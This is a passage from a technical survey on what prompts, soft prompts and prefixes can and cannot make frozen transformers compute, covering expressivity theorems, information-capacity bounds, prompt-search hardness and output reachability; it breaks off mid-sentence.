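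Recognising an emotion or the topic of an encyclopaedia entry is hardly a new skill for a chat model, yet the prefixes performed worst every time. Even when an ability is present in the weights, a few examples may not be enough for gradient descent to find the prefix that brings it out. The comparison also favours LoRA somewhat. Haonan Wang and colleagues describe the parameter counts as similar, but 32 prefix vectors for LLaMA2-7B contain at most 8.4 million numbers, while a rank-64 update to just one square attention matrix in each layer contains 16.8 million.

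They trace the problem to the competition for attention between the prefix and the input. If all tokens have equal scores, 32 prefix vectors take half the attention from an input of 32 tokens, but only 1% from an input of 3,200 tokens. Training can raise the prefix's scores until it takes half the attention from the long input as well, but then it takes 99% from the short one. As models read and write longer texts, a fixed prefix has to work over a wider range of lengths.

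PrefixMemory-Tuning avoids the competition by moving the learned part out of the softmax. For a token with query $q$, the head's output becomes

$$\mathrm{Att}(x,X)+M^\top\phi(q),$$

where $M$ is a trainable matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The input keeps all its attention, and the second term does not shrink as the text gets longer. This is hardly a prompt any more. Haonan Wang and colleagues point out that if $\phi(q)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wq+b)$ with trainable $W$ and $b$, the new term is a small MLP. The repair works by giving the model new trainable weights that act on each token separately, much like those of an MLP layer, so its success says little about prompts that leave the computation unchanged.

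The evidence conflicts on how many parameters it adds. *PEML* (2026), which proposes a rival method, puts the number at about 537 million, which matches one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers. But Haonan Wang and colleagues measured almost the same peak memory as for LoRA. That is easier to explain if each attention head has its own 128 × 128 matrix, which would add about 17 million parameters in total.

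Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, compare prefixes and LoRA at a matched size. A compiler model with 4 billion parameters reads a task description and generates a prefix or a LoRA update for a frozen Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, so neither is tuned separately for each task. The tasks include repairing badly formatted data and sorting messages by urgency, and the test descriptions did not appear in the compiler's training. With written instructions alone, the small model gave exactly the right output 9.8% of the time. A generated prefix raised this to 50.4%, a LoRA update of the same size to 56.5%, and a rank-64 LoRA update, about three and a half times as large, to 65.7%.

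The jump from 9.8% to 50.4% shows that a frozen model can do far more than its results with a written prompt may suggest. But the small model may not have already known how to do all these tasks, because the compiler, a larger model trained on millions of examples, can add information to the prefix that the small model lacks.

LoRA leads by about six points at equal size, and the larger update adds another nine. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review of LoRA, attributes the method's popularity partly to its flexibility, since an engineer with more memory and computing power can raise the rank. Lengthening a prompt has helped less. Lester and colleagues gained little from using more than 20 vectors. Li and Liang found that prefixes stopped improving at about 10 vectors for turning tables into text and 200 for summarisation. Their longer prefixes fitted the training data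 better but did slightly worse on the test.

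## Whether the limits hold for deep transformers with ordinary weights

The theorems about prompting rarely describe the same situation. They differ in where the weights come from, how many layers the model has, what the input looks like and how much error they permit:

| Result | Weights | Layers | Input | Error allowed | Can prompts do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, universality | from the proof | many | several tokens | small on average | yes |
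| Hu and colleagues, universality | from the proof | one attention layer | several tokens | small on average | yes |
| Petrov and colleagues, functions on a sphere | from the proof | one | one token | small at every input | yes |
| Qiu and colleagues, computable functions | from the proof | a fixed number | any length | none | yes |
| Hsu and Lai, Hölder functions | random | one | one token | small on average | yes |
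| Wang and colleagues, two examples | any that meet the conditions | one | two tokens, one of them shared | none | no |
| Meyer and colleagues, shared token | any that meet the conditions | one | several tokens, one of them shared | none, or small with one head | no |
| Petrov and colleagues, attention ratios | any | the first | two or more tokens | none | no |
| Wang and colleagues, invertible models | any that meet the conditions | many | two inputs that need equal outputs | none | no |
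| Petrov and colleagues, double histogram | trained | 4 to 32 | ten digits | some | not in the experiments |

In every result where prompts are universal for inputs of several tokens, the proof constructs the weights. Only one result uses random weights, and it covers a single input token. The proofs of failure concern one layer, except for the theorem on invertible models, which limits the prompt's norm and covers only tasks that require identical outputs for different inputs. The rows of the table therefore don't contradict each other, but no theorem in it covers the case an engineer faces, with trained weights, many layers, several input tokens and a small permitted error.

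Whether the limits hold depends less on the permitted error than on the weights. The result for two-example datasets concerns an exact fit, but Meyer and colleagues' bound rules out even a near fit for similar datasets in a layer with one head.

### How a fixed attention pattern can coexist with universality

Two rows still seem to contradict each other. A single prefix vector pulls a head's output towards one fixed point, whatever the weights, but Hsu and Lai's prompts make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any Hölder function.

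The difference lies in the number of prefix vectors. Take two inputs, A and B, of one token each, for which a head returns 15 and 25, and suppose the task is to swap these outputs. One prefix vector can't do it, because raising 15 to 25 requires a value above 25 and lowering 25 to 15 requires a value below 15. Two prefix vectors with the values 30 and 10 can. The middle columns show the exponentiated attention scores:

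| Input | Prefix vector with value 30 | Prefix vector with value 10 | The input token itself | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 15) | 5 | 1 | 1 | (150 + 10 + 15) / 7 = 25 |
| B (value 25) | 1 | 5 | 1 | (30 + 50 + 25) / 7 = 15 |

Queries of $(1,1)$ for A and $(-1,1)$ for B give these scores if the prefix keys are $(0.805,\,0.805)$ and $(-0.805,\,0.805)$ and each input scores zero against itself. The prefix takes six sevenths of the attention from both inputs, but it pulls A towards 26.7 and B towards 13.3 because the two queries divide that share differently between the prefix vectors. With many prefix vectors, the point each input is pulled towards can follow the input closely, which is how Hsu and Lai's prompts work.

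The earlier swap of 15 and 25 was impossible for a prefix of any length because both inputs had the same query, so attention divided the prefix's share in the same way for both. The attention limit also has no effect on a one-token input, because it preserves the ratio between the weights of two input tokens.

The limit applies again when the input has a second token. Suppose that every input ends in the same token, which attends equally to itself and everything before it, and that the first token has the value 0, 1 or 2. Attention then outputs an average for each of the three inputs. A prompt changes all three numerators by the same amount and all three denominators by the same amount, so the outputs are always evenly spaced. If the targets are 0, 1 and 0, at least one output misses by 0.5 or more, however long the prompt is. An MLP layer after attention could correct this, but only if its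 frozen weights happen to put a nonlinearity in the right place. Hsu and Lai's theorem therefore can't extend to all two-token inputs without additional components.

Petrov and colleagues' universal transformer for sequences has those components. They explain in a footnote to the revised version of their first paper that this transformer can approximate any function without changing its attention mechanism. Its frozen attention combines the tokens in one way that works for every target, so the prefix only has to supply the last step. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe the construction's approximation rate as "not studied", although the original paper derives one for functions on a sphere.

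### What a prefix can do that retraining a head cannot

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that retraining an attention head's weights cannot reproduce everything a prompt does. When the head receives one token, the softmax has only one score, so the attention weight is always 1. The output is then an affine function of the token (a linear function plus a constant), whatever the head's trained weights are.

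A prefix makes the weight depend on the token. Let the input be a number $x$ with value $x$ and a score of zero against itself, and let a prefix vector have the value 0 and the score $x\ln 3$. The head returns

$$\frac{x}{1+3^x},$$

which is 0, 0.25 and 0.2 at $x=0$, 1 and 2. An affine function that matched the first two values would return 0.5 at $x=2$.

For a head without bias terms, some prefix has this effect exactly when the query and output matrices are both nonzero. The theorem assumes that the prefix's keys can be chosen freely. A soft prompt gets its keys from the frozen key matrix, so the condition on the weights is stricter for soft prompts. If $W_k^\top W_q$ is zero, every soft prompt leaves the head affine. The theorem excludes heads with a built-in extra key and value, which act like a permanent prefix.

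In a complete transformer layer, the MLP layer can supply the missing nonlinearity. One ReLU neuron is enough to produce

$$0.25x-0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which matches the prefixed head at all three points and stays within 0.06 of it in between. More neurons give a closer fit, by the classical theorem about MLPs. ReLU layers produce straight pieces, so they never reproduce the curve exactly, but a wide enough layer can meet any positive tolerance. On one-token inputs, the prefix's advantage is therefore mostly an advantage over attention without an MLP layer.

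A prefix can let a transformer count repeated tokens in cases where training its MLP layers cannot. When the input is several copies of the same token, a transformer with no positional encodings, or with relative ones that affect only the attention scores, computes the same value for every copy. The weighted average of these values is therefore the same for one copy as for ten, and this remains true in every later layer, whatever the weights. Adding one prefix vector with the value 0 and the same score as each copy makes the average 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4 of the token's value for one, two or three copies.

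Abbasi and Hooshmand cite a related proof by Luo and colleagues that transformers with relative positional encodings cannot approximate certain continuous functions. LLaMA uses such encodings, but its inputs normally begin with a start-of-text token, which already acts as a prefix.

### A task on which prompts beat self-attention

*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) proves that prompts can outperform self-attention on a classification task. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and mixes relevant tokens, which indicate the label, with irrelevant ones. In a small version of the task, each input has ten tokens, and the four relevant ones all equal $(1,y)$. The other six are all $(0,0)$ in half of the inputs and all $(-3,-3y)$ in the rest.

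Self-attention that averages its outputs over the tokens and applies a linear classifier gets 50% of the labels right, whatever its weights. In the second kind of input, the large irrelevant tokens reverse the sign of the average, so a classifier that labels one kind correctly mislabels the other. A prompt can get every label right by acting as a query for tokens with a positive first coordinate. With the query $(3,0)$, the relevant tokens receive at least 93% of the attention. The softmax also matters, since a prompt with linear attention gets at most 75% right on a variant of the task.

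But the self-attention in this comparison has no MLP layer. For a token $(u,v)$, two neurons can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v-1),$$

which equals $y$ for every relevant token and 0 for every irrelevant one. The average over the ten tokens then has the right sign every time, without any attention. So the theorem shows an advantage over retraining attention, and a very small trained MLP layer removes it.

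The set-up also differs from ordinary prompt tuning. Oymak and colleagues train a classifier together with the prompt, and they prevent the input tokens from attending to the prompt. The prompt's position therefore gathers information from the input, whereas a prompt at the front of a causal model can only supply information to the input tokens. Their work also addresses whether training finds the prompt, which the universality theorems leave out. They prove that in this data model the first few steps of gradient descent learn a good prompt and classifier from a nearly optimal number of examples.

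### What a second layer changes

To see how a prefix can change attention in the layer after it, Petrov and colleagues follow one prefix vector through two attention layers, leaving out MLP layers, residual connections and layer normalisation. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's original output for token $i$, $\mu$ the prefix's value and $a_i$ the share of attention that the prefix takes. The second layer receives $a_i\mu+(1-a_i)t_i$. If $s(u,v)$ is its score for a query from $u$ and a key from $v$, the new score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

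$$a_ia_j\,s(\mu,\mu)+(1-a_i)a_j\,s(t_i,\mu)+a_i(1-a_j)\,s(\mu,t_j)+(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,s(t_i,t_j).$$

The third term lets the prefix change which tokens receive attention. Suppose every share is one half and the original scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If $s(\mu,t_j)$ is 0 for the first token and 6 for the second, the new scores are 0.5 and 1.5, plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the second token now receives more attention than the first.

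The prefix gives the second token the same bonus whichever token is attending, so a weaker limit remains. Suppose a second query originally scores the two tokens 0 and 2, the reverse of the first query's scores. Retraining the query and key matrices could swap the two queries' preferences, but with one prefix vector and equal shares, the first query always favours the first token more than the second query does. Unequal shares, additional prefix vectors or an MLP layer between the two attention layers can each loosen this restriction.

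Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes probably remain much less expressive than retraining in deep models. The *Atlas* concludes from the same algebra only that a prefix can't directly impose a new interaction between queries and keys within a layer, and that this doesn't establish an impossibility for the whole network. The *Atlas*'s conclusion is better supported because the two-layer formula leaves out the MLP layers.

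In the two-dimensional example with the shared token $x_0=(0,0)$, adding a second layer lets one prompt nearly fit both examples. The other tokens were $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the targets at $x_0$ were the same two vectors, and no prompt could fit both examples with one layer. With a second copy of the same frozen layer stacked on top, and with causal attention, the outputs without a prompt are $(4.86,0)$ and $(0,4.86)$. A prompt of four zero vectors changes them to $(1.98,0)$ and $(0,1.98)$, within 0.03 of both targets.

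The same four vectors give only $(0.33,0)$ and $(0,0.33)$ in the one-layer model. In the second layer, $x_0$ receives the other token's content again, so the outputs start too far apart instead of too close together, and the prompt only has to dilute them. Prompts may still fail to fit other targets in the two-layer model. But a dataset that no prompt can fit in one layer is not necessarily a counterexample for a deeper transformer, and the cone argument would need a new proof there.

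In a bidirectional model, the prompt's positions can also attend to the input in the first layer, using queries that the engineer chooses, much as in Oymak and colleagues' model. The input tokens can then attend to the results in the second layer. The attention limit doesn't cover this, because it concerns only how input tokens attend to one another. A prompt at the front of a causal model can't work this way, because it cannot attend to the input that follows it.

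Depth also complicates the comparison between soft prompts and prefixes. In a one-layer example with one input token, a prefix can do strictly more, because a soft vector's key determines its value while a prefix sets the two independently. Li and Liang, and Petrov and colleagues, assert that this gap is general. The *Atlas* proves it only for this example and leaves open whether it holds generally for causal models and how the two methods compare in bidirectional models.

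### What would settle the question for trained models

For trained deep models, the evidence that prompts are limited comes from experiments such as double histogram, where poor training may explain some of the failures. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they describe apply to large pretrained transformers.

Some experimental evidence points the other way. Wang and Lin (2025), cited by Hsu and Lai, observed that prompt tuning lets randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets effectively. Together with the untrained transformer that predicted coin flips when given a tuned soft prompt, this suggests that prompts can do more than select learned abilities. However, memorising a finite dataset doesn't constrain the outputs between the data points, and random weights may be easier or harder to exploit than trained ones.

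A theorem about almost every choice of weights would answer much of the question. It could show that, for a transformer with at least two layers and inputs of at least two tokens, soft prompts can approximate every continuous function unless the weights belong to a set of probability zero. Trained weights might belong to that set, but a tiny random change would almost surely move them out of it. The opposite result would show that, for some finite dataset and a whole region of weight space that includes the weights training produces, no prompt can bring the error below a fixed positive level.

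Part of the answer can be measured for a particular model. GPT-2's smallest version has the same width and number of heads as BERT-base, so in a single layer a prompt cannot independently control all 1,536 output numbers of two examples at a shared last token. For the full twelve-layer model, an experimenter could calculate how each of these numbers, taken before the final layer normalisation, responds to a small change in each prompt coordinate, and find the rank of the resulting matrix. A rank of 1,536 at even one prompt would prove that prompts can move the two outputs independently in every direction, at least by small amounts. Because the model's functions are smooth, the same would then be true at almost every prompt of that length. If the rank stayed below 1,536 however long the prompt was, the shared-token limit would still hold for all twelve layers of that model.

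Larger changes would need a training experiment with a control. The experimenter would train prompts of increasing length towards random target outputs, and also towards outputs that the model had produced with some other prompt of the same length. The second kind of target is the control, because a prompt of that length is known to reach it. If training reached the control targets but stalled on the random ones at every length, the likely cause would be a limit on what prompts can express. If it stalled on both, the result would mainly reflect the optimiser's limits.

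## How much information a prompt can carry

Even if a trained transformer had a prompt for every function, each prompt would have to carry enough information to single out its function. There are $V^k$ hard prompts of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so each carries at most $k\log_2V$ bits, or about 15 bits per token for LLaMA-7B's 32,000-token vocabulary. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 32,000 of the possible eleven-token answers. Yu and colleagues extend the count to models that sample their answers by noting that a prompt can give at most two answers a probability of a half or more, at most ten a probability of a tenth or more, and so on. Most possible answers are gibberish, though, and a short prompt can carry more than enough information to select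 among the useful ones.

In theory, a soft prompt has infinitely many settings, but computers store numbers with finite precision. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate that a vector of 2,048 coordinates at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough to encode 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. To use this capacity, the model must also respond differently to different vectors. Two prompts count as one if they are so close together that the model's outputs barely differ.

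### A limit proportional to the prompt's length

Meyer and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any transformer whose token vectors have bounded length. Let $r$ be the maximum length, $L$ the transformer's Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. If a prompt has $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, $(3Lr/\epsilon)^{dn}$ balls of radius $\epsilon/L$ are enough to cover the space of prompts. All prompts in one ball give outputs within $\epsilon$ of those at its centre, so any target that one of them matches to within $\epsilon$ lies within $2\epsilon$ of the centre's outputs.

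Suppose the prompt has to fix the outputs for $k$ inputs of $m$ tokens each. The targets near one centre make up at most a fraction $(2\epsilon/r)^{dmk}$ of all possible targets, so the share that prompts can reach is at most

$$\left(\frac{3Lr}{\epsilon}\right)^{dn}\left(\frac{2\epsilon}{r}\right)^{dmk}.$$

Meyer and colleagues use $3\epsilon$ in the second bracket, which gives a slightly weaker bound. With their constants, the share falls exponentially once

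$$k>\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\epsilon)}{\log(r/3\epsilon)}.$$

(The theorem as printed omits $m$, but the proof includes it.) The number of input-output pairs that a prompt can reliably fix therefore grows at most in proportion to $n/m$.

With $r=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $L=1{,}000$, each prompt vector can fix at most 8.6 output vectors, so a prompt of 20 vectors can fix at most about 17 pairs of ten tokens each. The cut-off is sharp because, for $d=768$, each output vector beyond the limit multiplies the bound on the reachable share by less than $10^{-401}$.

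The limit depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ only through its logarithm. Constants multiply from layer to layer, so the limit loosens roughly in proportion to depth. In a constructed transformer, steep ramps make $L$ enormous, which loosens the limit enough for a single very precise token to select any table.

For the limit to be truly linear, $L$ must not grow with the prompt. Take one attention head in which $W_k^\top W_q$ and $W_v$ have spectral norm 1, and tokens of length up to 3. Meyer and colleagues quote one estimate that gives about 313 for 100 tokens and grows with the square root of the sequence length, and another that holds for any length but gives 1.8 billion. Measuring a change by the largest movement of any single vector works better. Attention takes an average, so if no vector moves by more than $\delta$, the head's output moves by at most

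$$\|W_v\|_2\big(1+2r^2\|W_k^\top W_q\|_2\big)\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ here for any sequence length.

Meyer and colleagues infer that listing input-output pairs in the prompt is the best possible strategy, up to a constant factor. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on how much information a prompt can carry. Listing pairs reaches that limit only if the model can find the right pair and copy its answer.

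### A limit for prompts of any length

A second theorem gives a limit that holds for prompts of any length. It treats a long prompt as a distribution, which records the fraction of the prompt's vectors in each region of space. Attention takes a weighted average, so 300 copies of one vector and 100 of another give the same average as three copies of the first and one of the second. At any given accuracy, only finitely many distributions produce distinguishable outputs. Once the number of pairs exceeds some $K$, the share of outputs that a prompt can reach therefore falls exponentially as pairs are added.

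The proof needs two repairs. The 400-vector prompt differs from the four-vector one in how strongly it dilutes the input, so the proof must also record the prompt's share of the sequence, which adds one number. The theorem also includes outputs at the prompt's own positions, which the task ignores. In a causal model those outputs are the same for every input, so most combinations of targets are unreachable regardless of the task. The second repair is to compare only the outputs at the input's positions. Both repairs work because the number of distinguishable prompts stays finite.

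The limit is far too high to matter in practice. Apart from a logarithmic factor, Meyer and colleagues' formula puts $K$ at about $(2Lr)^d$, or roughly $10^{231}$ for $d=768$ even if $Lr$ is only 1. The theorem limits what the best prompt of any length can do. It does not show that lengthening a prompt makes the results worse, although Meyer and colleagues call it the first formal proof that transformers get worse with long contexts.

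### What one vector holds in practice

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a single soft vector can make a frozen model reproduce. For each text, they trained one vector in front of the input until the model, given the vector and the text so far, predicted at least 99% of the next tokens correctly. They used passages from old books and sequences of random words. They also measured the information gain, which is how many bits of the model's uncertainty about the text the vector removes:

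| Model | Coordinates | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Bits per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

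For the largest model, the random texts were half as long as the book passages, but the information gain was almost the same (4,541 bits). Bits are therefore a better measure of the vector's capacity than tokens. When the text is ordinary prose, the model can predict much of it without the vector, so the vector only has to supply the rest.

At 16-bit precision, the 8B model's vector could store 65,536 bits, and the measured gain uses about 7% of that. With the values of $r$, $\epsilon$ and $L$ used above, the Lipschitz argument allows nearly 15 bits per coordinate, compared with a measured 1.2. A hard prompt would still need at least 287 tokens from the same vocabulary to match the measured gain from this one vector.

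Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as the limit of $n/m$ allows. One vector made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 512 tokens, and sixteen made it reproduce 7,168, or 448 per vector.

A learned vector can score 99% on reproducing a text even if the model can't generate that text by itself, because the test supplies the correct text before each token. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors cluster in the first two tokens. When the model has to generate the text by itself, one early mistake makes everything after it wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that scored 99.1% with the correct text supplied scored 0.4% without it. *Memory Tokens* (2025), which also reports that one learned vector can make a frozen model reproduce a text, uses the same kind of accuracy score.

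Tarasov and colleagues instead start with one token and add another only when the model perfectly reproduces all the tokens so far. By this stricter standard, a vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average, or about 4,400 bits, so the earlier estimate was roughly right.

These figures are lower bounds. In another version, the researchers computed each vector from 256 trainable numbers through a trainable linear map. The map still produces ordinary input vectors, so it cannot raise the true capacity. Yet the average for SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 335 tokens to 957, which means gradient descent had missed better vectors in the earlier version.

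Capacity also depends on the frozen model. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. Qwen3-8B stored 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. They conclude that capacity rises steadily with depth and model size, but their results include exceptions. SmolLM2 stored 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, perhaps because they didn't retrain the full model. With four layers, it also stored more than the much larger Qwen3-8B.

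A vector that stores a text perfectly may not be a useful prompt. Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector in front of the text it encoded and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the best continuation. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%. On a test that required written answers, it fell almost to zero, although a random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text from the vector.

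Some of the capacity also depends on generating the text one token at a time. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made Llama-3.1-8B output 724 tokens in a single pass from one learned vector followed by copies of another learned vector. For natural texts, single-pass generation often recovered about half as much information as step-by-step generation, where the model can use the text it has already written.

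Copies of a single vector failed even for two-token texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need one vector to absorb surplus attention. A simpler explanation is that, without a different vector in front, Llama processes every copy identically, for the same reason that it can't count repeated tokens. It can then only output the same token over and over.

In all these experiments, the prompt has to produce one fixed text. A prompt that teaches a function has to produce different outputs for different inputs, which may be harder. Petrov and colleagues tried to switch a model from German to Spanish with a trained prefix, and failed. Choosing among 4,921 translations for each of 4,921 words would take about 60,000 bits. The prefix had 67,584 numbers, so it would have had to store about 0.9 bits per number, more than the Pythia vectors held. Limited capacity could explain why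 a prefix learned only part of the vocabulary, but it is unlikely to explain why this one learned almost nothing.

### Hard prompts that are too short or too long

Longer prompts can carry more information by a counting argument, but Yu and colleagues prove that length also dilutes attention in softmax transformers. Because the vocabulary is finite, attention scores stay within fixed limits, so the question's share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows, and the prompt's share shrinks as the answer grows.

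If a prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example as the square root of the answer's length, then the prompt changes the average loss per token by less than any chosen amount once the answer is long enough. How long the answer must be depends on the model. If the question is short and all tokens have equal attention scores, a 100-token prompt gets only 1% of the attention at the 10,000th answer token, but if each prompt token scores 5 points higher than the answer tokens, the prompt still gets 60%.

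A small change in average loss can also correspond to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model starts an answer in French with probability 0.01 and always continues in the language it started in. A prompt that raises this probability to 0.99 reduces the loss on a French answer by 4.6. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token, yet the model now almost always answers in French. The loss is calculated with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so once the answer is under way, the model can get most of the prompt's information from those tokens instead.

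At the other extreme, a prompt much longer than the question and answer makes the model treat all questions with the same length and last token almost alike, as mentioned earlier. If $N$ such questions have $N$ different answers, the answers share a total probability of at most one, so the average loss is at least about $\ln N$. For four questions that is 1.39, no better than guessing among the four answers. Again, the prompt length at which this happens depends on the model.

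These limits seem to contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem that a hard prompt can make one transformer compute any computable function. Yu and colleagues reply that the settings differ, because Qiu and colleagues construct a special Turing-complete transformer, while other positive results use soft prompts or constructed models. This is only part of the explanation, because Yu and colleagues' theorem that hard prompts are not universal covers every transformer of the kind they define, including constructed ones. A prompt of polynomial length can also list the answers to two questions, so a lack of room is not the obstacle.

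The important difference is that Qiu and colleagues use hardmax attention, which can give all its weight to one token however long the prompt is. With softmax and bounded scores, a prompt long enough to specify two long answers leaves too little attention on the question to choose between them. If the answers have a fixed maximum length, this problem does not arise, and Yu and colleagues construct a transformer that can give any set of answers to a suitable set of known questions.

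Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only specially constructed transformers, not trained models. One of the constructed transformers averages all its tokens and checks how often a particular token occurs. In the example, that token makes up at least 5/8 of the sequence with one question and at most 3/5 with the other, so the model can still distinguish the questions.

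### Hints for competition problems

Yu and colleagues tested prompt length on 90 AIME problems. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt was a summary of the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long as the solution. The long prompt contained all 90 summaries. The table gives the number of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Model | No prompt | Short | Proportional | Long |
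|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

With the short prompt, the first mistake tended to come later in the solution, which fits the theory. But the proportional prompts also contained the main idea of each solution, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prompt length. A hint of the same length for a different problem would have been a useful control.

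The models always did worse with the long prompt than with the right hint alone, and in one case a model followed a method meant for another problem. They still did much better than with no prompt, so they could often find the relevant hint among the 90.

### Finding a prompt and knowing whether it generalises

A good prompt may exist and still be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some hard prompt of polynomial length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed prompt by running the model. To show that it is NP-hard, they convert any 3-SAT formula into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Finding the best prompt is therefore also NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. The hard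 cases use transformers built for the proof, however, so finding good prompts for trained models may be easier.

A prompt that works on the examples used to choose it may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For prompts of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, their bound requires about 90,000 examples to estimate a prompt's success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to each possible prompt reduces this to about 5,400.

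The proportionality is unavoidable in the worst case. In Yu and colleagues' counterexample, every possible training set has its own prompt, which determines which questions the transformer answers correctly. For a training set of 100 examples, a prompt of 42 tokens is long enough to do this. The transformer then answers all the training examples correctly, but fewer than 10% of questions overall. Prompts for trained models can generalise from far fewer examples. Dorovatas and colleagues tuned soft prompts on a single mathematics problem, and those prompts still generalised.

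### When the prompt leaves the task unclear

So far, whoever chose the prompt knew exactly what the model should do. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) study the case where the model must infer the task from a user's words. They treat the prompt as a message sent through a channel of limited capacity. The user puts the task into words, the system turns the words into an internal representation, and the rest of the model receives only that representation.

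Suppose there are $K$ equally likely tasks, which together make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all use, and the representation carries at most $B$ bits about which one the user means. Mguni and colleagues measure error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the ideal ones. They assume that no representation serves two of the tasks well, so that for any pair, the average error is at least $\delta$. At most one task can then have an error below $\delta$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify the right task from $B$ bits. Together these give an average error of at least

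$$\alpha\delta\left(1-\frac{B+1}{\log_2K}\right)$$

whenever the bracket is positive. With 1,024 tasks and 5 bits, the system must confuse tasks at least 40% of the time.

The main example is a patient who describes pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity is a number between 0 and 1, each answer covers a range of 0.1, and the best the model can do is guess the middle. When the right treatment varies around the true severity with a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing the middle leaves an average KL divergence of about 0.042, which more training data cannot reduce. A 100-point scale would make the divergence 100 times smaller, so the error comes from the coarseness of the scale rather than from language as such.

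Ten tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary can in principle distinguish about $10^{45}$ tasks, so the limit matters mainly when users leave out information or the system loses some of what they wrote. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that $B$ measures the information that remains after both steps, and that a longer context does not necessarily raise it. They don't estimate $B$ for any real model. Their claim that a larger model cannot remove the error holds only if $B$ stays fixed, and a larger model may well preserve more of what the user wrote.

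They also describe an error that remains even when the model has complete information about what the user wants. Suppose the right probability that a patient needs urgent care is 0.9, but a safety rule stops the model from reporting more than 0.6. The best permitted answer still has a KL divergence of 0.23 from the right one. More information in the prompt cannot reduce this error, because the rule restricts the output.

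## How far prompts can steer a deployed model's behaviour

Steering a deployed model with prompts raises three questions: whether some prompt makes the model produce a particular output for a particular input, whether a single prompt makes it respond correctly to every input, and whether anyone can find such a prompt. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions with terms from control theory, the engineering field that studies how inputs steer a system. An output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt produces it. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting text. Controllability does not guarantee that a single system prompt will work for every starting text, because each text may need a different prompt.

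### Reaching a particular output

In *What's the Magic Word?*, an early study of reachability, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the text, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on every model. When it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest without a prompt, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time.

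For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, success on Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But some of the least probable tokens needed four prompt tokens or fewer, and among the targets the search reached, original rank had little relation to the prompt length required. An output's low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that a prompt cannot produce it.

The failures are harder to interpret, because a search can miss a prompt that works. In principle, though, some tokens could never be the single most probable, whatever the prompt. A language model scores each token by the dot product of the model's final vector and that token's output vector. If one token's output vector is the average of two others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both.

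Bhargava and colleagues also prove a bound for one attention head. Let $a$ be what an input token collects from the input alone, and let $a_\perp$ be the part of $a$ perpendicular to the target output. The prompt has to cancel that part, and no prompt of $k$ tokens can do so if

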